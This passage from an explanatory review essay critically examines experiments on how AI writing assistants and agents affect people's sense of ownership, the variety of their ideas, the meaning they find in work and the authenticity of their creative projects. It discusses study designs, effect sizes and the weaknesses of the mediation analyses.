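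The second experiment is even less useful for judging whether ownership stays intact, because Maier and colleagues don't report average ownership for the participants who worked without AI or compare it with the other groups'. Only the first experiment therefore supports the finding that people feel less ownership in question mode than when working alone.

### The ordinary chatbot and the range of ideas

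If many people consult the same model, their ideas may become more alike, which matters most to organisations that collect ideas from many people. Maier and colleagues report that question mode avoids this problem and even makes ideas more diverse. In both experiments, it led to more diverse ideas than the single rewrite did, but the ordinary chatbot matched it in the first experiment and led to clearly more diverse ideas in the second.

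This second result is easy to overlook because the researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. They had predicted that question mode would produce more diverse ideas than the chatbot. The chatbot's ideas were more diverse instead, so the test gave a p-value of 0.999, which can be mistaken for no difference. The chatbot's lead was 0.48 standard deviations, about as large as question mode's lead over the single rewrite in ownership.

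Suggestion mode was even less consistent. Its ideas were less diverse than the chatbot's in the first experiment but the most diverse in the second. Maier and colleagues think inventing a product makes people look for real needs, so suggestions serve as inspiration, while repurposing car parts encourages people to adopt what the chatbot offers. This explanation is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Nobody can yet predict which mode will produce the most diverse ideas on a new task.

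A high diversity score is not always a good sign either. The researchers suspect that some chatbot users strayed from the task, and one published submission supports this. It lists garden seating made from old car seats, headlights as garden lamps, a steering wheel as a garden feature and dash cams for watching wildlife or elderly parents. Such a text differs from the others partly because it is a jumble. The score can also reflect writing style. Two of the three published examples from model-led mode open with the word "Transform", and 101 proposals written by the same model to the same length will look alike even if the ideas behind them differ.

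The ten-word limit complicates the diversity results more than the ownership results. Maier and colleagues compared each person's first idea with the final one and found that diversity rose from about 0.37 to 0.43 in question mode and fell from about 0.50 to 0.41 in model-led mode. They infer that questions broaden ideas and rewrites narrow them. But the model-led ideas were much more diverse at the start, perhaps because ten-word fragments share few words and details. Much of the fall may come from turning those fragments into full sentences, and the two modes ended with similar diversity by this measure.

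### Idea fixation, and why timing might matter

Maier and colleagues attribute the weakness of suggestion mode partly to idea fixation, the tendency to stay close to an idea one has already seen. A fully worked-out suggestion leaves people less to add than a question, which can have several answers. Nicholas Kohn and Steven Smith showed in 2011 that people produce less varied ideas when they see other people's ideas during a brainstorm. Other researchers found that early and repeated examples improved creative work, so examples may help or harm depending on when they arrive. According to one theory of group brainstorming, an idea from outside can prompt new associations in memory but can also interrupt a train of thought.

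An LLM can supply as many examples as someone wants, even before they have thought of any themselves. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether it makes a difference if people think first. They asked 60 people to write arguments for a health claim, either that excessive daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions or that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and each request returned about four short arguments. The other half had to write and save at least three arguments of their own before they could use it, a requirement that is a simple form of what researchers call cognitive forcing. The study did not include a group that worked without AI.

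| | AI from the start | AI after three own ideas | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (1–7) | 3.42 | 4.40 | 0.70 |
| Ownership (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.99 | 0.84 |
| Credit to oneself (1–7) | 3.37 | 4.27 | 0.57 |
| Credit to the AI (1–7) | 5.37 | 4.23 | −0.79 |
| Creative self-efficacy (1–7) | 4.63 | 5.30 | 0.69 |
| Number of ideas | 3.9 | 5.6 | 0.49 |

(The effect sizes for the five ratings follow from the published means and standard deviations.)

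The differences in the ratings are all statistically significant, but the difference in the number of ideas narrowly misses the usual threshold (p = 0.063). People who had the AI from the start also submitted arguments that overlapped more with the AI's (d = 0.75), though each person's set of arguments was about equally varied in both groups. The experiment therefore found fixation in the sense of copying what one has seen, but not in the sense of having a narrower range of ideas.

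Some participants described having little left to do. "The AI did all the writing," wrote one who had used it from the start. "I just read it to make sure that it makes sense." Another felt the AI produced ideas so quickly that there was no point in putting thought into it. In the other group, a participant said the AI had only "added to my core ideas or helped to explain them properly".

The difference in creative self-efficacy is smaller than it first appears, because about 40% of the final gap existed before the task began. Qin and colleagues measured confidence beforehand, and the group that would write first scored higher (5.36 compared with 5.09). Confidence then fell by almost half a point among people who had the AI from the start and hardly changed among the others.

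### The chain from autonomy to ideas

Qin and colleagues used a statistical model to trace how timing might produce these effects. In their account, writing first gives people more autonomy, autonomy increases ownership, and ownership increases creative self-efficacy, which leads to more ideas. Ownership also leads people to claim more credit for themselves and give less to the AI.

Writing first raised autonomy by 0.98 points, and each additional point of autonomy came with 0.63 more points of ownership, so the route through autonomy accounts for about 0.62 points (0.98 × 0.63) of the 1.03-point difference in ownership between the groups. Qin and colleagues call the mediation complete because the remaining 0.41 points, an estimated 40% of the effect, were not statistically significant, but that is a weak reason with only 60 people.

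The later links in the chain are weaker still. Each additional point of ownership came with 0.37 more points of creative self-efficacy, and each additional point of self-efficacy came with 1.6 more ideas. Multiplying all four links gives about 0.36 extra ideas, out of a difference of 1.7 between the groups. Unless that difference was due to chance, most of it came about in some other way.

Qin and colleagues also assumed the order of the links in their model. They assigned only the timing at random, and participants rated their autonomy, ownership and confidence in the same survey after the task. People who happened to produce many good arguments may have felt confident as a result and then recalled being in charge. The model fits the data almost perfectly, but it includes nearly every possible link between its variables, so a close fit was almost guaranteed.

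Another reason to doubt the link from autonomy to ownership to credit is that the questions may measure the same belief three times. The experiment measures autonomy as the average of two ratings: how far people felt they were writing with the AI's help, and how far they felt the AI was writing with theirs. The ownership scale asks, among other things, whether the person was the main contributor, and the credit question asks how much credit the person deserves for writing the text. Someone who believes they wrote most of the text will give a high answer to all three.

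### How much follows from writing three ideas?

That belief was also largely correct. People who wrote first had at least three ideas of their own before they saw the AI, and they submitted 5.6 on average. If they kept the first three, the study design ensured that more than half of a typical submission was their own work. People who had the AI from the start submitted 3.9 ideas and could take all of them from the model. The two groups may disagree about who the main contributor was because each is accurately describing what happened. The smaller overlap with the AI's arguments is also almost inevitable, because people who wrote first had not yet seen those arguments when they began.

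An experiment could separate timing from contribution by having both groups write three ideas unaided, one group before using the AI and the other afterwards. Or it could ask about ownership of each idea separately and compare only the ideas that people wrote once the AI was available. Qin and colleagues did neither, so their experiment can't establish that writing ideas before using the AI has an effect beyond ensuring that people contribute something.

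For a designer, this may not matter much. A writing tool that asks for three ideas before it offers any will produce documents that contain more of the user's own thinking, and the user will recognise this. The result is useful even if the explanation is unexciting. It matters more for claims about psychology, such as the claim that early AI use damages people's belief in their own creativity. (Whether using AI affects how creative people are later, without it, is a separate question.)

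The experiments by Maier and colleagues also show that writing first is not enough to protect people's sense of ownership. People in model-led mode always wrote their idea before the AI did anything, but still felt much less ownership than people in question mode. In the timing experiment, by contrast, the three early ideas stayed in their own boxes, and the AI's suggestions appeared beside them. Writing first probably protects ownership best when the AI leaves the person's contribution recognisable.

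### A larger test of timing

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, avoided the problem of the three compulsory ideas by not requiring a set number of arguments. In a preregistered experiment, 393 people played members of a city council deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water that it had contaminated. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents of varying reliability and write an essay explaining their decision. GPT-4o was available for the first third of the time, for the last third, throughout, or not at all. Under each time limit, the early and late groups therefore had the AI for the same amount of time.

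The essay score mainly counts valid arguments, with extra points for citing and evaluating the documents and deductions for errors.

| AI available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had half an hour, those who started without the AI tended to write better essays, although no two groups differed significantly. The evidence that timing matters is that the effect of when people got the AI depended strongly on how much time they had to write (p < 0.001). Getting the AI late did not make people score higher than those who never had it, but it did make their arguments less one-sided.

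Among people who had the AI only at the end, those given 30 minutes made 1.8 more arguments that the AI had not supplied than those given 10 minutes. Among people who had it only at the start, the difference was 0.28, even though those given 30 minutes worked alone for 20 minutes after losing access to it. They seem to have settled on the AI's arguments and stopped looking for others, which is close to fixation. This is better evidence than the timing experiment that an early answer can limit a person's own thinking, because people with early and late access had the same amount of time alone. Zhi and colleagues did not report ownership.

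With only 10 minutes to write, people who had to start without the AI wrote the worst essays of all, and 38% of them said they had not been able to use it effectively. Those who had it from the start scored about twice as high. Qin and colleagues recommend that tools delay AI help until users have produced their own ideas, but their participants had no time limit and averaged between ten and twelve minutes on a fairly simple task. With a ten-minute deadline, the same delay could leave too little time to use the help at all.

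## Advertising teams: more output, more similar work

In the experiments so far, the AI mostly offered text, questions or suggestions, and the person decided what to do with them. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral (2025) tested an AI agent, a program that can also act by itself in a shared workspace. They randomly paired 2,234 Americans either with another participant or with an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. This produced 493 human pairs and 1,258 human-AI teams. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as it could for a real think tank's annual report.

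The agent could chat, write and edit ad copy, and choose or generate pictures, but only the person could submit an ad. Ju and Aral did not tell participants what kind of partner they had, though 94.5% of those with an AI worked it out.

| | Two people | A person and an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ads per team | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Ads per person | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Share of text written by the partner | 50% | 58% |
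| Text quality (1–7) | – | +0.32 |
| Image quality (1–7) | – | −0.14 |
| Distance from the average ad | – | −0.094 |

(The last three rows show the difference from human pairs.)

People working with an AI produced 50% more ads per person than people in human pairs, though human pairs made more ads per team. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so the 50% figure compares an AI partner with a human one and does not measure how much the AI adds to a person's output. Human pairs also had to agree on each ad before submitting it, so someone working alone might have been faster than either member of a pair.

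### How the teams divided the work

Ju and Aral measured delegation as the partner's share of the characters entered into the ad copy. In human pairs the average has to be 50%, because the two members' shares add up to 100%. People working with an AI delegated 58% to it. Because the measure counts only characters, a headline that a person dictated in the chat and the AI typed would count as delegated. The software also attributed any jump of more than ten characters to the AI, so it could have counted text that a person pasted in as the AI's.

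People working with an AI made 73% fewer edits to the ad copy themselves but sent 56% more messages. They spent less of the chat on building rapport and more on the task, with requests such as "Can you generate an image with a professional looking person at a desk?" The AI's share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points around when they praised its work, but there was no such rise around praise between two people.

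Ju and Aral's companion paper, *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), analyses the same human-AI teams, whose agents had randomly assigned personalities. It found explicit pushback from the agents in under 1% of messages. Despite the paper's title, the three strongest pairing effects all lowered ad quality. Extraverted people working with a conscientious AI produced the worst ads. Ju and Aral suspect that these agents carried out people's plans without questioning them, but the share of messages containing questioning barely differed (33.1% compared with 33.5%).

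### How the ads did

The quality scores come from 1,168 people who had not made any of the ads. They preferred the text from human-AI teams and the images from human pairs, and were equally likely to say they would click on ads from either type of team.

Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. Ads from the two kinds of team did not differ detectably in click rate, cost per click or how long people read the report afterwards.

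The researchers argue that this overall result hides a benefit from the AI's better text, which they estimate raised the click rate by about 1%. With an average click rate of 0.14%, that is one or two extra clicks for every 100,000 times an ad appeared. The estimate also relies on a mediation analysis, and the well-written ads may have been better in other ways that raised clicks.

### How researchers measure sameness

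Like Maier and colleagues, Ju and Aral compared texts by their embeddings, which are vectors that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the first number represents how much an ad is about technology and the second how much it is about people.

| Invented ad | Vector | Similarity to A | Distance from the average |
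|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Explore our digital future" | (4, 3) | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| B: "Meet the people behind the screen" | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| C: "The year in data" | (5, 0) | 0.80 | 0.14 |

The usual measure is cosine similarity. It is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors, adding the products and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. All the vectors here have length 5, so the similarity of A and B is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Distance is 1 minus similarity.

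To score a whole group, researchers often average its vectors, here (4, 2.33), and measure how far each text is from that average. The mean distance in the example is 0.07. If the writer of C had instead written an ad with A's vector, the mean distance would fall to 0.01, though no single ad would look worse.

Similarity scores are comparable only within a study. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025), stories written without AI scored 91 out of 100 for similarity to their group's average, but 83 when the researchers compared them in pairs.

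In Ju and Aral's experiment, ads from human-AI teams were 0.094 closer to their group's average, from a baseline of about 0.30. That is roughly 0.7 standard deviations, judging by the published standard error. Part of the difference may arise because human pairs more often left out the headline, main text or description, by 15 to 17 percentage points for each, and an ad with a missing part will tend to lie further from the average. Aral told Fast Company Middle East, in *The creative risk of letting AI do all the work*, that the images start to look alike too, but the paper's diversity measure covers only the text.

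Among people with an AI, those who delegated more produced better-rated text, but their ads were more alike. They also made fewer ads, although the magazine reports that they were more productive. The link between delegation and similarity is too weak to explain the whole loss of variety. Extrapolating to no delegation at all closes only about half of the gap in variety with human pairs. But people chose how much to delegate, so this is a rough estimate at best.

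Ju and Aral also state that teams whose messages focused on the task showed "no diversity collapse", because the share of task-related messages had no significant association with diversity. This means task-focused teams lost no more variety than other human-AI teams, but it gives no reason to think they lost less.

### Earlier evidence from stories and brainstorming

The best-known demonstration of this pattern is an older study, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). In it, 293 people wrote eight-sentence adventure stories. Some worked alone, some could request one three-sentence plot idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

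Access to up to five AI ideas raised ratings of stories' novelty by 8.1% and of their usefulness (here, whether a story suited its readers and might be publishable) by 9.0%. Writers with low scores on a creativity test gained the most, while those with high scores gained almost nothing. But stories by writers with access to AI were more similar to their group's average, by 0.87 points out of 100 with one idea and 0.72 with up to five.

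Doshi and Hauser describe these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among unaided writers. Similarity itself rose by about 1%, though later papers sometimes repeat the percentages as if it had risen by a tenth. The effect is moderate, at around 0.5 standard deviations.

Each participant wrote only one story, so the experiment could not show whether individuals also became more repetitive. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) asked 33 people for many ideas each, such as ways to make a stuffed toy more fun. The participants used ChatGPT for half of the tasks. For the other half they used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the musician Brian Eno and the artist Peter Schmidt with prompts such as "Turn it upside down".

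With ChatGPT, ideas were closer to the average of everyone's ideas than with the cards (d = 0.47, p = 0.038), but each person's own list was about as varied. People also took less responsibility for their ideas, giving themselves 48% of it on average with ChatGPT and 64% with the cards. One said it "felt like I should have some stake in the answer". Only one participant had pasted in the chatbot's output wholesale.

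The result on similarity is fragile because the study had so few participants, and other measures did not support it. Participants produced about as many unique ideas with either tool. The ideas of those who wrote some down before turning to ChatGPT were no more varied than the ideas of those who didn't, though participants chose for themselves whether to do this.

### Why each person can gain while the group loses variety

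A chatbot can give many people the same suggestion, even if it is new to each of them. Suppose 100 writers each have a different plot that readers would rate 5, and a chatbot offers them all the same plot, which readers would rate 6. Each writer does better by taking the suggestion, but if they all take it, a publisher receives 100 versions of one story. Real suggestions vary more than this, but Lennart Meincke, who studies AI brainstorming, told Knowledge at Wharton that fewer distinct ideas are to be expected because "they all come from the same underlying distribution".

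Anderson and colleagues point out that users can see when their own list becomes repetitive and ask for something else, but cannot see what other users are submitting. Even if they could, it might not change much, since a writer who turns down the better plot ends up with a weaker story, while everyone shares the benefit of variety. Doshi and Hauser therefore compare the situation to a social dilemma.

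Whether this is a dilemma depends on how much harm the loss of variety does, which none of these experiments measured. Doshi and Hauser's raters read six stories each, drawn from all the groups. Someone reading only AI-assisted stories might soon find them less novel, which would shrink the advantage a writer gets from using AI. On X, Ju and Aral scored each ad separately, so a campaign of near-identical ads would not have shown up as a failure. A company that wants a consistent campaign may prefer similar ads, but the loss of variety does more harm to one looking for a single exceptional idea.

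### Can better design remove the sameness?

Wan and Kalman blame the similarity on how Doshi and Hauser used the model. Every plot idea on a given topic came from one prompt, which writers could not change. When Wan and Kalman ran that prompt 30 times, the plots had an average similarity of 91 out of 100. They then had GPT-4o write plots as ten invented characters, such as a comedy lover from the Caribbean. Plots by different characters had an average similarity of 83.

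When 97 people wrote stories with or without these plots, the plots did not make the stories more alike. Stories by people offered one plot scored 0.49 points lower for similarity than unaided stories, and those by people offered up to five scored 0.36 lower. Neither difference was significant, and the study was too small to show that the characters increased variety. But the margins of error rule out increases in similarity as large as those Doshi and Hauser found. The main weakness is that no group received the ordinary plots, so the comparison relies on an earlier experiment. Nobody rated the stories, so the gain in quality may also have disappeared.

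Ju and Aral's results are a reason for caution, because the ads converged even though the agents had different personalities. Each agent was set high or low on each of five traits, giving 32 combinations. Such traits probably affect how an agent behaves towards its partner more than what it writes about. Fast Company Middle East reports that complementary personalities reduced the loss of diversity, but the abstract of the personality paper covers only quality, teamwork and ad performance.

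The Oblique Strategies cards may be a different remedy. People's ideas were more varied with the cards than with ChatGPT, even though everyone drew from the same small deck. Using the same source therefore doesn't have to make people's ideas alike. Anderson and colleagues think the cards helped because they were too vague to use as answers, so people had to interpret them.

How similar the work becomes also depends on which part of it the AI does. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), people wrote metaphors and explained them. The metaphors became more alike when an AI supplied them, but not detectably so when people wrote their own and the AI helped only with the explanation. But the explanations drifted towards a common style. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), stories became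 more similar in genre when people only confirmed the AI's work, but not when they helped find and outline the idea.

Some arrangements increase variety. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people and AIs produced more diverse stories over repeated rounds than networks of only people or only AIs. The ordinary chatbot in Maier and colleagues' second experiment also produced more varied ideas than question mode did. However, a meta-analysis of 19 studies by Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer found that AI use made people's work more alike overall, most strongly when they were generating ideas, as described in Dolan's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026).

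Newer models have not removed the problem. Dong and Yakura had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 Anthropic model, imitate each of their writers from details such as age, education and first language. Its metaphors were only about 75% as diverse as those of people working without AI. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that better prompts made single ideas more novel, but different models' ideas remained similar and leaned strongly towards digital technology. This limits what people can gain by switching chatbots. However, *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), which repeated its tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, suggests that newer models may respond more strongly to instructions to adopt a character. These tests examine what models write by themselves, and people who receive such ideas may still take them in different directions.

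Individual users have little reason to apply any of these remedies. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, writers who took the AI's ideas generally got higher creativity ratings, even though the metaphors as a whole became less varied. A company that collects many people's ideas, or a provider that serves many users, is better placed to vary the prompts because it can see how similar the results have become.

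## Copying from AI at work, and creative work that feels less one's own

The advertising and story experiments mainly judged what people produced. People also care whether their work feels worth doing and whether they recognise themselves in it, and two 2026 studies seem to disagree about how AI affects this. Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that professionals felt less ownership of their work and found it less meaningful when they copied from an AI, but not when they used it to work on their own ideas. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) found that people felt less authentic about creative work they had made with AI, but did not distinguish between ways of using it.

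### Copying one text, then writing the next

Lee and colleagues recruited about 270 people who worked in human resources, communications and management, and gave them writing tasks like those in their jobs. For the first task, they assigned each person to write without AI, develop their own ideas with an AI's help, or have an AI generate the text and paste it in. Everyone answered questions about the experience, then wrote a second text without AI and answered the same questions again. The session took 20 to 30 minutes, according to *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, Penn State's account of the paper in *Scientific Reports*.

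| People who copied, compared with people who wrote both texts unaided | After the first text | After the second text |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological ownership | nearly 20% lower | – |
| Meaningfulness of the work | nearly 10% lower | still lower |
| Confidence in doing the task without AI | nearly 10% lower | still lower |
| Enjoyment and satisfaction with the result | up to 29% higher | satisfaction 21% lower |

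Ownership is missing from the lasting losses that Penn State lists. That is unsurprising, because by then everyone was rating a text they had written themselves. The other losses were still present after the second task, minutes later, when the measurements ended. (How people perform once they lose access to AI is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

People who had collaborated with the AI scored about the same as unaided writers on ownership, meaningfulness and confidence, but the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest loss. In Maier and colleagues' experiment with car features, ownership was 18% lower in model-led mode than without AI, close to the figure for copying in Lee and colleagues' experiment. It was about 7% lower in question mode, the nearest equivalent to collaborative use. If Lee and colleagues divided their participants evenly, each group had about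 90 people, and a comparison of that size would fail to detect a loss the size of the one in question mode about a quarter of the time.

The low ownership scores among people who copied are unsurprising, since they had written nothing. The loss of meaning needs more explanation. Yin suggests that people who watch an AI do their task well come to feel unnecessary. If so, just knowing that an AI had done the creative part might make a task feel less meaningful.

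*When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants all rated the same three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. The researchers told each participant, at random, that the slogans came from either an AI or a human professional. Crediting the AI lowered the meaning people found in the task by only 0.07 standard deviations. It had a clearer effect on whether they accepted an invitation to add a slogan of their own. About a quarter of participants did, and the AI label reduced that share by 3.4 percentage points, mostly among the Dutch.

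Knowing that an AI did the creative work seems to take away little meaning by itself, at least for people judging slogans they were never expected to write. Having almost nothing to do probably matters more. The instructions in Lee and colleagues' experiment may also have contributed to the loss of meaning. Copying text because a researcher said so is fairly pointless compared with pasting in a routine notice at work, which at least finishes a job.

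### Why the reversal matters

Copying was the most pleasant way to do the first task. An employer who surveyed staff right after it would conclude that copying improves their working lives, but would conclude the opposite after the next task. Most of the experiments on ownership and AI measure satisfaction or enjoyment only once, right after people use the tool, if at all, so they would miss the later drop.

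The 21% figure is easy to misread as a fall from people's own earlier score. It compares those who had copied with those who had written both texts themselves. Suppose the unaided writers rated their satisfaction at 5 out of 7 both times. A score 29% higher would be 6.45, and one 21% lower would be 3.95, so the satisfaction of someone who had copied would have fallen by almost 40%. (The numbers are invented, and 29% is the upper end of the reported gains, so the true fall may be smaller.)

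The drop in satisfaction could be a contrast effect. After submitting a polished text that took no effort, people may find their own second text worse and more tiresome to write. Yin favours an explanation of this kind and expects people who copy to become reluctant to do the task by hand. But a difference in practice could produce the same result. Before the second task, the unaided writers had already written one text of this type, while the people who copied had not. The second texts by people who had copied may really have been worse, in which case their lower satisfaction was accurate. Having outsiders rate the second texts would help to separate the two explanations.

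A second questionnaire after ten minutes can't show what happens over months of use. Nikolova and colleagues cite an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which access to ChatGPT raised job satisfaction, but the gain had disappeared two weeks later. The losses that Lee and colleagues found might also fade, or they might grow as employees copy more texts.

The early pleasure does not appear everywhere either. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT the next. Those told to contribute no ideas and only confirm or reject what the AI produced were less satisfied than those who planned the story themselves or worked with the AI throughout. Overall, students finished about 36% faster with AI, but those who only approved its work were no faster than the other two groups. Raters also found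 the approved stories less interesting than the ones the same students had written alone (4.72 out of 7, compared with 4.96). People may enjoy copying less when the result is no better than their own work.

Large surveys of workers give less cause for concern than the experiments. Those that Nikolova and colleagues review find little connection between AI and job satisfaction, and a Finnish study found none between satisfaction and how intensively people used AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being*, which surveyed 360 employees three times, found that those who used AI more felt better at work, partly because they found their work more meaningful. That may be because people with good jobs get better tools and more freedom in using them. But the surveys could also be right without contradicting Lee and colleagues, because few people spend their days copying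 from AI. In early 2026, US workers used generative AI for about 5% of their working hours.

Job satisfaction may also affect how much meaning and ownership people lose when they use AI for a task. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster about 408 people, reports that using AI lowered both, but less so among those who were highly satisfied with their jobs.

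### Creative works made alone and with AI

Workplace memos are rarely a form of self-expression, so Carson and colleagues studied things people had made for themselves. Across three studies, two in the United States and one in Britain, they recruited 651 people who used AI at least twice a week. Each person described, in random order, one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, and rated both. Writing and visual art were the most common choices, and few participants had been paid for either work.

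The British study of 250 people was preregistered and had the most complete set of questions. Authenticity is the average score on six statements about feeling like oneself while making the work. Love is the average score on three statements about the work, including "It contains love".

| Average rating (1–7) | Made alone | Made with AI | Difference (dz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 6.21 | 4.97 | 0.88 |
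| Love | 5.60 | 3.92 | 0.83 |
| Connection between self and work | 5.43 | 4.15 | 0.70 |
| Positive emotions | 5.47 | 4.56 | 0.66 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 4.81 | 4.21 | 0.41 |
| Guilt | 1.41 | 1.84 | −0.35 |
| Disgust | 1.29 | 1.57 | −0.31 |
| Shame | 1.40 | 1.66 | −0.27 |

(The effect size dz suits studies in which the same people give both ratings. It divides the average difference by the standard deviation of people's individual differences, so it is not directly comparable with Cohen's d.)

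The gaps were similar in the American studies. In the first, authenticity was 6.14 for work made alone and 4.95 for work made with AI; in the third, it was 6.15 and 5.30. The first study also found that motivation was lower with AI (4.08, compared with 4.93 alone), while guilt (2.16, compared with 1.48) and shame (1.99, compared with 1.55) were higher, though negative emotions as a whole did not rise detectably.

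Carson and colleagues call guilt, shame and disgust the "existential ick" of using AI, which is a stronger term than the scores justify. In Britain, the average scores for AI-assisted work were all below 2, where 1 meant "very slightly or not at all", so most people can't have felt much of any of them. People also felt fairly authentic while working with AI, scoring above the middle of the scale, and almost completely authentic while working alone.

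They also rated their AI-assisted works as less creative than those they made without AI, by almost a point. By contrast, readers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment found stories written with AI ideas more novel. The works and judges differed, but makers may well rate a piece lower because they had help with it, which readers cannot do if they don't know about the help.

### Does love explain the difference?

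*Made in the Image of the Creator?* mainly argues, based on a mediation analysis, that AI-assisted work feels less authentic because it contains less of its maker's love. In the British study, love was 1.68 points lower for work made with AI, and each additional point of that gap came with an authenticity gap about 0.4 points larger. Multiplying the two gives 0.68 points, or 55% of the total authenticity gap of 1.24 points.

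Carson and colleagues then tested love alongside four other possible explanations, namely that AI-assisted work took less effort, was worse, was less unique or would sell for less. Love still accounted for 0.51 points, compared with 0.16 for effort and 0.05 for quality. Uniqueness and price made no detectable contribution. In a separate analysis that held effort constant, the gaps in authenticity, love and positive emotions remained, but the gap in intrinsic motivation disappeared. People's lower motivation may therefore have more to do with how little work a piece took than with the use of AI itself.

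These results make it unlikely that people simply like whatever took them the most effort. But they don't show that a lack of love causes a lack of authenticity. Participants rated both in the same questionnaire, so people who felt like themselves while painting could have concluded afterwards that the picture contained love.

The comparison with other explanations also favored love, because "I felt authentic" and "It contains love" are both warm things to say about a personal project, while effort and price are much cooler judgements. If love and authenticity both partly measure attachment to the work, love would fit the results better than the other explanations even without causing them. The timing experiment by Qin and colleagues had a similar weakness.

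The third study was meant to settle the question by changing how much love people felt. Before rating the work they had made alone, half of the 200 participants read a passage about the passion that goes into creating things and described what they had felt passionate about. The other half read that creative work can be routine and described the parts they had felt little passion for. The average love scores were 5.97 in the first group and 5.64 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the authenticity scores hardly differed (6.19 and 6.10).

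Carson and colleagues suggest that love for one's own work may be too persistent for a short passage to change. The test was weak in any case. In this study, a one-point difference in love came with about a half-point difference in authenticity. Even if love affects authenticity as they propose, raising it by a third of a point should raise authenticity by less than 0.2 points, which a study of this size would usually miss. The manipulation also targeted work that already scored close to the top of the scale. A better test would try to increase people's love for the AI-assisted work, where scores have much more room to rise.

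### Which works people chose to recall

A more basic problem is that the Essex studies did not assign people to create works with or without AI. Participants had made that choice themselves, sometimes years earlier, and they also chose which works to describe. In the survey of everyday tasks by Wei and colleagues, people tended to hand over jobs they cared little about. If participants in the Essex studies had used AI for a quick birthday verse and worked alone on a novel, the verse would have felt less authentic and less full of love than the novel even if they had written both alone.

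The motivation scores support this suspicion. The scale measures people's reasons for making each work, such as "To express my true self". People usually have these reasons before they begin, so someone may turn to AI because they have little to express. Carson and colleagues instead interpret the lower scores as an effect of AI on creators.

People also had more unaided works to choose from, and the best of a hundred works will usually mean more to its maker than the best of five. A 40-year-old can choose from everything they have made alone since childhood, but could hardly have made anything with a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

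The researchers checked whether the two sets of works were of similar kinds, and they mostly were. The exception was crafts, hobbies and DIY, which made up 59 of the 250 unaided works in the British study but only 25 of those made with AI. This category includes things like hand-knitted blankets, which are almost the standard example of an object that contains love. Even works of the same kind can differ greatly in how much they matter, which can't be determined from the type of work or whether anyone paid for it.

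Asking each person about both works also encourages them to compare the two. In the British study, the gaps in love, connection and positive emotions were larger when people described their unaided work first, while the gaps in shame and disgust were larger when they described the AI-assisted work first. The gaps in authenticity and guilt did not depend on the order, so they are somewhat more trustworthy.

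Carson and colleagues chose this design because they doubted that a laboratory task could make anyone feel love or authenticity. Their doubt is reasonable, because other researchers have had to study ownership using postcards from imaginary holidays and stories about three random nouns. Lee and colleagues made the opposite compromise. They controlled who used AI and how, but studied texts their participants had little reason to care about.

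### Is copying the problem, or any use of AI?

In the Essex studies, AI-assisted work includes both a generated logo that someone pasted in and a novel that someone spent a month revising with AI. If copying caused all the harm, the average gap could come mostly from people who had copied, and the results would agree with those of Lee and colleagues.

The only evidence on whether the degree of AI use matters comes from a question that asked people to rate the AI's role from 1 (little or none) to 7 (almost complete creation of the work). People felt less authentic when the AI's role was larger, but the correlation was only −0.13, which explains less than 2% of the variation. Carson and colleagues infer that any degree of AI use seems to reduce authenticity.

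That inference goes too far, because how much an AI did is different from how passively a person used it. The two people in the survey by Wei and colleagues who had AI illustrate their books gave it a large role but still felt that the books were theirs. The correlation would also be weak if AI-assisted pieces felt less authentic because people use AI for projects that are less personal to them, since how much the AI then did would matter little.

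Both results could also be right, because a work email and a poem have different purposes. A manager who drafts a staff notice with an AI's help loses little if the phrasing is not quite hers, but the phrasing may be what matters most to someone writing a poem. Collaborating with an AI could therefore make personal creative work feel less authentic without making ordinary work feel less meaningful. To test this, researchers would have to let people choose a project they care about and then randomly assign them to work alone, collaborate with an AI or approve its output.

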